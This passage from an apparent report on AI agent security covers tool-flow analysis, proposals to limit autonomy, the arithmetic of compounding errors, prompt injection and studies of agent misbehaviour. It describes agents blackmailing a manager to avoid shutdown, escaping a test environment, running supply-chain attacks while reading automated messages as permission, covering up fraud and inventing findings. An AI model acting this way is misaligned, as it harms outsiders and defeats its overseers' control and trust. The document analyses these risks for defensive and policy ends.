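In *ACaM*, Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) propose a way to automate this. They start from the observation that a model chooses a tool by reading a short description and never sees the code. They imagine a weather tool that returns a forecast as promised but also reads a file of credentials and sends them out over the network. Every ordinary use leaks the credentials, and the model has no way to notice.

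ACaM examines an agent's source code without running it. It first maps the tools and the channels through which data can pass, such as files, network connections and shared memory, and labels each channel public, internal or secret. It then traces where secret or untrusted data could travel, and repeats the process until nothing changes. A language model helps with questions of meaning, such as whether a check in the code controls a user's privileges, but it can't overrule what the code analysis has established.

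Tracing the whole agent matters because tools that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. In one example, a news tool stores its access key in shared memory, and a second tool sends the contents of that memory to a server that holds the user's preferences. An agent that calls both tools sends the key to a server that doesn't need it.

Santra and colleagues ran ACaM on 43 real agents and found 123 routes by which an attacker might run code or expose credentials. They confirmed by hand that each route exists in the code. That isn't proof that an attacker could use every route, but the researchers also built working attacks for ten of the flaws they found. Two of these attacks ran hostile code as soon as the agent loaded a tampered file, before the model had made any decision, so testing or safety training the model would not have prevented them. In a smaller set of 24 agents,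 the analysis cost less than a dollar and took about a minute per agent.

The method works only on agents written in Python, needs their source code and can't analyse what happens inside remote services. It also assumes the worst case, in which the model might call any of its tools in any order. The result shows what the agent could reach, but doesn't estimate how likely it is to do so.

For an agent with a few narrow tools, such a map may be most of what a security team needs. It is much less informative about a general coding agent. The agent that repaired the calendar program had a tool for running commands, and analysing the tool's code would show little more than that it can run almost anything. What the agent could achieve with the tool also depends on the model's skill, which can't be learned from that code.

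### Where foresight comes back in

An organisation can set permissions for its own agents but not for a criminal's, so Koch recommends different controls for each. He recommends defending against criminals' agents with logins that phishing can't defeat, fast patching, better detection and the ability to recover. He recommends controlling an organisation's own agents with limited tools, human approval, audit records and a way to undo their actions.

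Least privilege still helps against an outside attacker, because it limits what he can reach through a stolen account. But software enforces those limits, and software has flaws. Koch describes Copy Fail, a 2026 flaw in the core of the Linux operating system that let a user with minimal rights take full control of a machine. An attacker couldn't exploit it from outside, but with any foothold on an unpatched machine he could ignore the permissions there. How well permissions hold therefore depends partly on how capable attackers' agents are at finding and using such flaws.

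Some resilience policies also depend on what kind of technology AI turns out to be. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups and expect three to help in any future. Those three cover protecting democratic institutions, building technical expertise in government, and practical measures such as early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. The fourth includes open model releases and competition among AI developers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these policies would help if AI is normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course, but a government can't tell when to do that unless somebody is tracking what the systems can do.

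Even measures that help in every future have to share a limited budget. A health ministry might have to choose between replacing hospital computers that it can no longer patch and stockpiling protective equipment against an engineered pandemic. Both are worth having, and the right split depends on how close each threat is and how bad it would be. Bernardi and colleagues recognise this, since their cycle of adaptation starts with identifying, forecasting and assessing risks, and they recommend that companies evaluate models before deployment. They also cite DARPA and ARPA-H, two American research agencies that funded work on hardening infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding flaws to spread.

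Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on evidence from actual use. They want more incident reporting and better research on how criminals use AI, about which they say very little is known. This should work well for phishing, since a large organisation sees enough attempts to learn quickly which defences are failing. But there are no small engineered pandemics to learn from, and the first clear incident might be the catastrophe itself. A ministry deciding how much to spend on preventing an engineered pandemic therefore has to rely on imperfect tests and forecasts.

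## The case for limiting autonomy

The six security agencies advise giving agents access in stages but set no upper limit, so an agent that behaves well can keep gaining access. Some researchers want a limit because they think the danger grows with the amount of control people give agents. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who helped develop modern AI, wants to build powerful systems that pursue no goals. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow the field down.

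### Five levels of control

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, divide systems into five levels and want developers to stop before the last. All four authors worked at Hugging Face. In their scale, the model gradually takes over decisions that people make at the lower levels. (A function here is a piece of a program that does one job, such as sending an email.)

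| Level | What the model decides | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything the program does |
| Router | When the program takes one prepared path or another | How each path works |
| Tool call | How a function runs | What functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how, and whether to continue | What functions exist |
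| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, since it can write and run new code | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product marketing, industry surveys and news coverage to see how autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. The simplest effect is that mistakes compound. A model that picks only one tool may pick the wrong one, but a multi-step agent then bases its next step on the wrong result. Steps that look safe individually can also combine to cause harm that nobody planned.

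Security changes most at the highest level of autonomy. Up to the fourth level, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from communicating with outsiders. At the highest level, an agent can write and run new code, which can create openings its developers did not foresee.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the value of a human check with a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported over 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. The check worked because those people had a second source of information, which someone who reads only an agent's own summary before approving its actions does not have.

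The review makes a reasonable case that more autonomy opens more ways for things to go wrong. But Mitchell and colleagues didn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm, so their work doesn't show how quickly the risk rises or whether the fourth level is the right place to stop. They also say they found no clear benefit in full autonomy, although they write that an agent becomes more useful as an assistant with every level.

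The top level is also hard to define. The agent that repaired the calendar program wrote code and ran it, which makes it fully autonomous according to the table. Elsewhere Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", and an agent confined to one folder doesn't do that. A ban on full autonomy would therefore either cover a tool that many programmers already use or depend on whether the constraints hold.

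Commercial demand works against any such limit on autonomy. In February 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had refrained from releasing agents that make purchases on their own. The 2025 catalogue by Staufer and colleagues already included Comet, which pays without asking first. Semi-autonomous agents, which Mitchell and colleagues accept, would satisfy some of this demand, but these agents face the competitive pressure that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

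### A system without goals

Restricting an agent's tools does not change its goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that removes goal-directedness and, as a second precaution, keeps the system's affordances (the actions open to it) very narrow. The paper argues that people could lose control of an AI system in a dangerous way only if it has intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, so removing any one of the three should prevent most kinds of loss of control.

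A system is goal-directed in this sense if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A program trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference unless someone makes one kind of answer count for more than another.

Goals are dangerous partly because people can't specify them exactly. Bengio and colleagues retell a story, which they call apocryphal, about a factory that met a quota for the number of nails by making tiny, useless ones. When the quota changed to weight, it made enormous nails that were just as useless. A more capable system is better at finding such gaps between instruction and intention. Staying switched on and controlling more resources also help a system achieve almost any goal, so an agent may resist shutdown even though nobody gave it that aim.

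Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) applied this reasoning to that year's incidents. He hypothesises that the misbehaviour comes from training, in which developers first teach a model to imitate text by people who were pursuing their own goals, then reward it for completing tasks and for giving answers that human raters like. He expects the misbehaviour to grow more severe as capabilities grow unless developers change this training. Poor containment also contributed to the incidents, and better containment would help whether or not he is right about the training.

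The alternative that Bengio and colleagues propose is called Scientist AI. One part, the world model, generates theories that could explain the available data. The other, the inference machine, uses all these theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. If $D$ is the data, $h$ is a theory and $\ell(h)$ is the number of bits needed to write the theory down, the weight of each theory is

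$$P(h \mid D) \propto P(D \mid h) \times 2^{-\ell(h)}.$$

A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and less if it is long. The probability of an answer $Y$ to a question $X$ is then the weighted average over the theories:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_h P(Y \mid X, h) \, P(h \mid D).$$

Suppose Scientist AI has to judge whether an ordinary agent can safely delete a folder of old logs. Two theories fit the evidence equally well and are equally long. If the agent is tidying up, the chance of harm is 1%. If the logs record a break-in, the chance of harm is 41%. The average is 21%, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 5% stops the deletion. A conventionally trained network might settle on the first theory, report 1% and let the deletion through.

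The penalty for length is also meant to keep out hidden agendas. A theory that contained secret instructions would need extra bits to describe them, and ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less likely before the system uses any data. Bengio and colleagues think this makes a hidden agent improbable, though they say the threat needs more research.

Even an honest prediction can influence events, as when an election forecast affects how people vote. Scientist AI would therefore keep no memory between questions, and users could ask for predictions about an imaginary world in which nobody sees the answer. It could still help with research by suggesting the experiments most likely to distinguish between competing theories, and human scientists would then run those experiments.

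### What exists so far, and how it could become an agent

When Bengio and colleagues published this plan, researchers had tried its inference methods only on specialised theories short enough for fairly small networks to generate. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the plan. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

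Its main published result since then, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), is a mathematical argument by a team led by Bengio that, under stated conditions, this kind of training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that to cause serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, but the training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. The argument's value depends on whether engineers can build a system that meets the conditions. In September 2026, when Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to the project, LawZero (2026) still described Scientist AI as in development.

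To check the actions of other companies' agents, Scientist AI also has to match their capabilities. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that a guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. He hoped to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models.

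A more basic difficulty is that a system with no goals can become part of an agent with very little work. In the process Bengio and colleagues describe, a user asks Scientist AI what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, has outside software carry out the answer, feeds back the result and asks again. The same loop turned a language model into the calendar agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking for plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals such as self-preservation, even though nobody trained the system to seek a reward.

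To prevent misuse, Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail that withholds any answer whose estimated risk is too high. This could work for a service that LawZero or a government runs, but someone who stole a copy of the system could leave the guardrail out. They accept that preventing misuse will also require security measures, laws and treaties.

LawZero still plans to allow some actions. When its system needs to search or use tools, separate code that people can audit will do so, behind a guardrail. The combined system could count as an agent under this report's definition. LawZero hopes to remove the training pressure that might give the model its own aims. If this works, it reduces the risk of misalignment far more than the risk of misuse.

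Demand for autonomous systems is also a problem. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars, and they expect competition between companies and between countries to favour more autonomous systems. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio acknowledged in January 2026 that most leading laboratories were still pursuing autonomous agents for quick profits and lower costs. A good research assistant might win over scientists, but a company that wants to automate its invoice payments needs a system that can act.

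### Building agents more slowly

Pacing would let companies keep building agents but give everyone else more time to prepare for them. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and the signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

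The one-sentence letter, quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented this as a call to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) more accurately described it as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

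*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, explains why the request should come early. If companies and governments don't lay the groundwork for cooperation in advance, they may be unable to coordinate when they need to, or able to do so only by much worse means. In its statement on the letter, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

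Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stated the case for more time after the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that the industry may have to pace development to leave "enough time for society to harden" against new capabilities. In the earlier notation, pacing moves $T$, the date of the danger, further away. It also reduces how far agents advance while defenders work. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every $\tau$ months and a defence takes $d$ months to build, that length grows by a factor of

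$$2^{d/\tau}$$

in the meantime. If pacing stretched the doubling time from eight months to 16, the factor for a two-year defence would fall from eight to about 2.8.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had already complained about the mismatch in speed, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. His September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, the news agency ANI reported, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

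A company that slows down alone mostly helps its rivals. Suppose two laboratories would both rather slow down together than race, but each does best if it races while the other slows, and worst if it slows while the other races. Each is better off racing whatever the other does, so both race. This is the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline, and it explains why people who run AI companies ask a government to help restrain them. Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only solution.

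Not everyone supports outside limits on AI. President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" it, the Associated Press reported. Earlier that month, he had said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary, according to the news site ETV Bharat, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Several companies held back their own products in 2026, but one company's restraint doesn't protect anyone from a less careful competitor.

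Foreign competition is a harder objection to answer. Willison (2026) notes that a few days before the letter appeared, Amodei warned in an Anthropic statement that authoritarian governments might build models more powerful than those made in the US. That would become more likely if only American companies slowed down, so the letter's request for an international effort is essential to the proposal.

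Pacing also has to start early to delay misuse, because open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones. Once a laboratory has a model that can attack a power grid, pausing its next model does little to stop others from reproducing the one it has. The laboratory would have to slow down before reaching that ability, which requires someone to anticipate it.

### Enforcing a limit

Any of these limits would need a way to tell whether an agent or a company is within it. Mitchell and colleagues call for new methods to verify that agents stay within their intended operating limits and can't override human constraints. Reading an agent's permissions is not enough. OpenAI confined its agents to a locked test environment in July 2026, and they got out. An agent with a fixed set of tools belongs on the fourth level only if it isn't skilled enough to get around that restriction, and finding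 that out requires testing its capabilities.

Scientist AI raises a similar question, because its users would have to know whether the guardrail is at least as capable as the agent it checks. Pacing would require governments to decide when to slow down and to confirm that everyone had done so. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* describes the letter as a request for a way to slow AI development that others can verify.

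Some rules need less testing because an inspector can check compliance without knowing what a system can do. Examples are rules on whether a shopping agent asks before it pays, or how much computing power a company used to train a model. A cap on computing power would be fairly easy to define, but the falling costs that Toner describes would soon make it outdated. By 2028, a cap set in 2026 could allow the kind of model it was meant to prevent, unless somebody kept testing the models below the cap and lowered it in time.

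## Whether acting in many steps changes the risk

Limiting an agent's autonomy is worth the drawbacks only if acting over many steps is itself part of the danger. A sceptic could say that a patient criminal with a chatbot can already do whatever an agent does by pasting in one command at a time, and that the agent only saves him that work. If so, agents only increase a familiar risk, and existing defences will be enough if people apply them faster and more widely.

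Agents differ from chatbots in kind where they require a defence that nobody needed against people using chatbots, and in degree where the old defence still works but has to be stronger or faster.

### Nobody between the output and the effect

A person who pastes a chatbot's commands into her own computer can reject the harmful ones. Suppose ten in every thousand commands would do damage, and she catches eight of them. An agent working without her would run all ten instead of two, and so do five times the damage. If she pastes commands without reading them, the agent is no worse. So far, the difference is one of degree, and it is large only for careful users.

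Acting in many steps changes more when the model is unsure whether it may do something. A chatbot that asks a question does nothing further until the person replies. Agents often run when nobody is there to answer, so the scaffold needs a way to keep the run going. In an AISI study, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) describe a standard choice, which is to send the agent a stock message telling it to go on and use its best judgement. The agent's question thus gets an automatic reply instead of a person's answer. Developers could make the scaffold stop and wait instead, but an agent that got stuck overnight would then do nothing until someone replied in the morning.

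### Errors that carry forward

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the compounding of mistakes that Mitchell and colleagues describe can matter. The simplest model treats a task as a chain that breaks if any link does. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability

$$P = p^n.$$

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
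|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Making a tenth as many errors lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long. The length at which it succeeds half the time is

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p},$$

which comes to 69 steps at 99% and about 690 at 99.9%.

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will complete a 1,000-step criminal task about once in 23,000 attempts, so a tester who tries it 50 times will almost certainly see only failures. At 99.9% per step, the agent completes the task more than a third of the time. This improvement makes a practically impossible task feasible, but it is less than one percentage point per step and could be mistaken for noise in a test of single steps.

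Real agents differ from this model because they correct some of their own errors. The calendar agent, for instance, ran the tests again after its edit. If an agent makes errors on a share $e$ of its steps and repairs a share $r$ of those errors before they matter, its effective failure rate per step is $e(1-r)$. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors in ten has an effective rate of 0.1%, so it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. Better checking can therefore let an agent complete longer tasks even if it makes just as many errors per step. AISI, quoted by Help Net Security, described agents that designed experiments and repaired their own tools during the Zero Energy test.

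Steps also differ in difficulty. A task may have 99 easy steps and one obstacle that a model can't get past however often it tries, so a tester learns very little from the average success rate per step. The all-or-nothing results on Zero Energy look more like this, since independent slips would more likely have given at least one of the models a mixture of successes and failures. Whether models fail through independent slips or at a single hard step, the ability to finish a long task can appear suddenly.

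Failure isn't always harmless, either. An agent that goes wrong 60 steps into moving a company's customer database may leave it half moved.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of web pages and emails all as text. Developers train models to give priority to the first two, but nothing in how a model works guarantees that it won't treat a sentence in an email as an order. Older software had a similar weakness, mistaking data typed into a form for commands. Programmers can reliably prevent that by passing data and commands separately, but language models have no equally dependable separation.

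Prompt injection may make a chatbot summarise a web page falsely, but it can make an agent misuse its user's access to files and accounts. In 2025 Willison called the combination of private data, untrusted material and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta". An attacker needs all three to steal data this way, so a company can prevent the theft by removing any one of them, without trusting the model's judgement.

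Long runs increase the risk of prompt injection because the agent reads more text. An agent that ignores 99.9% of planted instructions still has almost a 10% chance of obeying at least one if it encounters a hundred. Attackers can also keep rewording their instructions until one works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol. That lowers the rate at which attacks succeed, but the agent's access still needs to be limited.

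### Labour that can be copied

A gang that wants to attack fifty companies at once needs many skilled people, who are scarce, expensive, and might go to the police. If it has one working agent, it can run fifty copies instead. Running an agent is already cheap in some cases. Help Net Security reports that a Zero Energy run with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours, at a median cost of $168.

Cheap labour changes which targets are worth attacking. If an attack costs $C$, succeeds with probability $q$ and yields $V$, it pays when

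$$qV > C.$$

Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 5% chance of success and would yield £20,000 if it worked. The expected takings are £1,000, so the attack isn't worthwhile for a criminal who has to spend £5,000 on skilled labour, but it is for one who can run an agent for £200. Koch therefore expects tailored attacks on small and medium-sized firms, which previously seemed too small to justify them.

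Koch calls the general effect "attack compression", meaning that agents cut the time, skill, cost or coordination that an intrusion requires without inventing new classes of attack. This is the clearest version of the view that agents bring more attacks of the kinds we already have. He expects something closer to packaged services, in which less skilled criminals buy or rent tools that run several stages of an attack for them, than to every petty criminal becoming an expert hacker.

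Copying also makes unreliability matter less to thieves than to honest users. A business can't use an agent that processes only 5% of invoices correctly, but a thief whose agent has the same success rate can run it against 100 similar companies and have a 99.4% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.95^{100}$) if the attempts are independent. They won't be fully independent, because copies of one model share its weaknesses and early failures may alert the other targets. Still, an agent could make crime profitable well before it is reliable enough for office work, so slow adoption by businesses is weak evidence that criminals find agents useless.

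### Side effects outside the task

An agent chooses how to do its task, and it can do things the task didn't call for, such as deleting somebody else's files to free disk space or changing a setting that other programs depend on. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, describes how OpenAI tried to measure this in a simulation of 54,218 tasks. Astra's work raised 34 serious flags, about one for every 1,600 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's raised 73, about one for every 740. At that rate, a company that gave Astra 100,000 similar tasks a day would still see about 60 serious flags.

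The arithmetic of long tasks applies to restraint as well as skill. If an agent has a small chance $s$ at each step of doing something it has no permission to do, the chance that it does so at least once in $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1-s)^n.$$

If an agent has a 0.2% chance of breaking a rule at each step ($s$), it has a 33% chance of breaking at least one over 200 independent steps. In a test of single replies, the same model would behave well 998 times in 1,000. The steps aren't independent in practice, because an agent has more reason to break a rule once every permitted approach has failed. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that some behaviours appear only over time, so short benchmarks may miss them.

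### An espionage campaign run largely by an agent

The best-known early case of agent misuse is a spying campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign, for example to approve moving to the next stage.

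If those percentages refer to working time, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. They may instead refer to the number of actions, which would make the gain harder to estimate because an agent can take hundreds of trivial actions while a person makes one important decision.

The agent's main weakness was that it frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have login details that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

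Outside security researchers doubted parts of the account. Anthropic didn't publish the technical traces that would have let other defenders look for the same intruders, and it didn't explain in detail how it arrived at 80 to 90%. Ars Technica quoted researchers who found it hard to believe that attackers got so much more out of these models than honest users did. Anthropic also corrected its description of the agent's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

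Anthropic had an interest in making its model look formidable, but also in not advertising that spies had used its product. It could see the activity on its own systems, so its account of the campaign is credible, but the percentage is best treated as a rough estimate. On this evidence, the agent gave the group more labour. It relied largely on common, publicly available tools, so the case fits Koch's account well. But the invented results are a failure of reliability, and a more reliable agent would have needed fewer people to check its work.

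### Whether refusals learned in chat carry over

Developers originally trained models to refuse criminal requests mostly in conversation. In *AgentHarm* (2024), Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues tested whether models also refuse when acting as agents, using 110 malicious tasks in areas such as fraud and harassment. Each task requires several tool calls, and the tools are simulated, so the agent can't hurt anyone. Some leading models of the time complied with many of the tasks even without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards). Simple jailbreaks raised compliance further and left the agents competent enough to do the work, which matters because a jailbreak that leaves a model confused is of little use for a task with many steps.

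Kumar and colleagues found similar results in a later study, also from 2024. They gave models a web browser, and the resulting agents often pursued harmful tasks that the same models refused in chat. By 2026 the Singapore Consensus treated this as a general pattern.

The models in both 2024 studies are now several generations old, and OpenAI says that Astra handles harmful agentic requests more safely than Sol did. If so, the gap comes at least partly from training data, and developers can narrow it.

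### Blackmail in a simulated company

In *Agentic Misalignment*, a study for Anthropic, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) staged a case of an agent turning on its employer, since waiting for a real one would not be a safe way to study misalignment. According to The Decoder, 16 leading models worked as email agents in simulated companies, with access to sensitive data and nobody supervising their messages. In one scenario, the agent reads that a manager is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The manager's plans also threaten a goal that the agent was given in its instructions.

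In that version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Fortune (2025) reports that in a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to take actions that led to an executive's death.

Lynch and colleagues found that a threat of replacement or a conflict of goals alone was enough to make some models misbehave, and that models almost never did so when neither was present. Telling the agents not to use personal information as leverage reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

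Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that their scenario left the agent few other options and put a useful secret right next to the threat, and said they knew of no such case in real use. The models may also have recognised that the scenario was fictional. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. This makes it less likely that the model was simply playing along with a story, although what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour.

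Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who work at AISI, mention the blackmail scenario in *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique of research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They compare this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. One of the ape researchers, Herb Terrace, reviewed videos of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted his signs. Summerfield and colleagues want fewer anecdotes, proper control conditions, and less language that attributes human motives to models. Lynch and colleagues did compare conditions, so the complaint about controls applies less to their work than to reports of a single striking transcript. But the worry about prompting applies fully, because a story that contains both a threat and a secret strongly suggests what should happen next.

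Another gap is that most such experiments test whether an agent will turn against its company. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tests the opposite danger, that an agent will be too loyal to its company. It gives agents company goals that conflict with ethical norms, and reports that they covered up fraud and violent crime.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) later reran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario with the published instructions and tools. The models refused in both, although some replies hit the length limit partway through the refusal. Newer models may be safer, or developers may have trained them on a scenario that had become famous. The study calls for harder and less public tests.

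### Attacks that nobody requested

Souly and colleagues started from real incidents, including one at their own institute, the AI Security Institute. The institute found that agents under test had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. To measure how readily models do this, the researchers needed a setting that looked real but could do no harm.

Researchers had a model write 100 scenarios in which an agent has to solve a difficult cybersecurity exercise against listed targets. In each, previous attempts have failed and the internet seems to be reachable by accident. Other language models made up the result of every command, so the agent's actions affected no real system. The main runs began with a summary of earlier work, like the one a long-running agent needs when its record grows too long for the model to take in. This let the researchers study behaviour late in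 a long task without running all of it. They ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters meant to block dangerous activity) switched off.

Souly and colleagues looked for supply-chain attacks, which means planting malicious code in software that other people maintain and rely on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). They tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. They regard all the rates as lower bounds within their test, because some agents were still trying when the run ended.

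Much of the behaviour depended on how clearly the instructions set the limits. The original instructions listed the networks in scope, and the public internet wasn't among them. The researchers took the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour in early testing and added one sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A clear rule is therefore an easy and effective precaution, but an agent that breaks the rule in 8% of runs still needs containment.

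In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always got the stock message, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In other runs it justified an attack on the grounds that the payload was harmless, that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, or that no other route was left. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission, and both were less likely to attack than Astra.

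The main doubt about these results is that Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes gave the simulation as a reason to go ahead. Belief in a simulation may therefore have raised the rate here, whereas the model in the blackmail study behaved better when it said it was in a test. But Souly and colleagues found that Astra also attacked targets it had previously described as probably real. Some of the flaws it claimed to see in the simulation didn't exist, such as when it dismissed a file's fingerprint as fake for having 63 characters, when it had 64.

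OpenAI's own tests ranked the models in the opposite order. According to Socket, OpenAI found that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results can be true because the scenarios differed and AISI's prompt for writing its scenarios included advice on what was likely to produce the behaviour. Neither result shows how often these models break rules in ordinary use, and a buyer who saw only one result could easily pick the wrong model.

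Evidence of this type may not show how agents behave outside the laboratory. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious limitations, not that loss of control is unlikely. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory. Responsible researchers may never be able to get such evidence for the most dangerous behaviours, because a fully realistic test could cause the harm being studied. The incidents of 2026 partly fill this gap. They show that agents do sometimes attack outsiders without being instructed to, but not how often this happens in normal use.

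### Which differences are new

Cheap copies of agents and faster attacks are differences of degree. Patches, passkeys and backups work against fifty agents for the same reasons they work against one human attacker, though a hospital that used to have a month to install a patch may now have a day. Weak refusals in agents are also a difference of degree, because developers already know how to train models to refuse and have to extend that training to tool use. So is reliability over long tasks, but small gains per step can add up to a sudden jump in what an agent can finish.

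Two of the differences between agents and chatbots are differences in kind. First, a stranger can turn an honest user's agent against her by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. Refusing malicious users' requests doesn't prevent this, because the user isn't malicious, so somebody has to limit what the agent can access while it reads untrusted material. Second, an agent can carry out an attack that nobody asked for. A chatbot could propose the same attack, but it would happen only if a person chose to go ahead. With an agent, the company has to contain and monitor its own tool. Security teams have long taken similar precautions against careless or dishonest employees, but they had no reason to apply them to a model when they were dealing only with chatbots.

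Both new dangers arise only when the agent can act before a person sees what it is about to do. This is a reason to limit autonomy at particular points, such as when an agent has just read an outsider's email or is about to contact someone outside the task. It is a much weaker reason to limit the number of steps in general. The calendar agent could take 1,000 steps in an isolated copy of the code and do less harm than an agent that sends a company's customer records to a stranger in one step.

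## How agentic capability is tested

A company that confines an agent to an isolated copy of its code relies on the agent being unable to escape. To check this, a tester has to let an agent try to escape and see how far it gets.

Older tests of language models mostly consist of questions. A computer security test might include a multiple-choice question about which command lists the files a user may change. No answer affects the next question, so a tester can use thousands of questions and report the share the model got right. A test of an agent starts with a working computer and a goal, such as reading a file that the agent's account has no permission to open. The agent has to find out what is on the machine, and anything it breaks can affect its later steps. It may succeed in a way the tester didn't anticipate, so the tester usually checks whether it read the file and gives less weight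 to how it describes its work.

### From a feared harm to a set of tasks

Designers of a capability test begin with a threat model, which describes who or what would cause harm and the abilities they would need. In 2023, the group that became METR was worried about an agent that could obtain money or computing power, copy itself and deal with whatever obstacles it met. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment et al., 2023) calls this combination "autonomous replication and adaptation".

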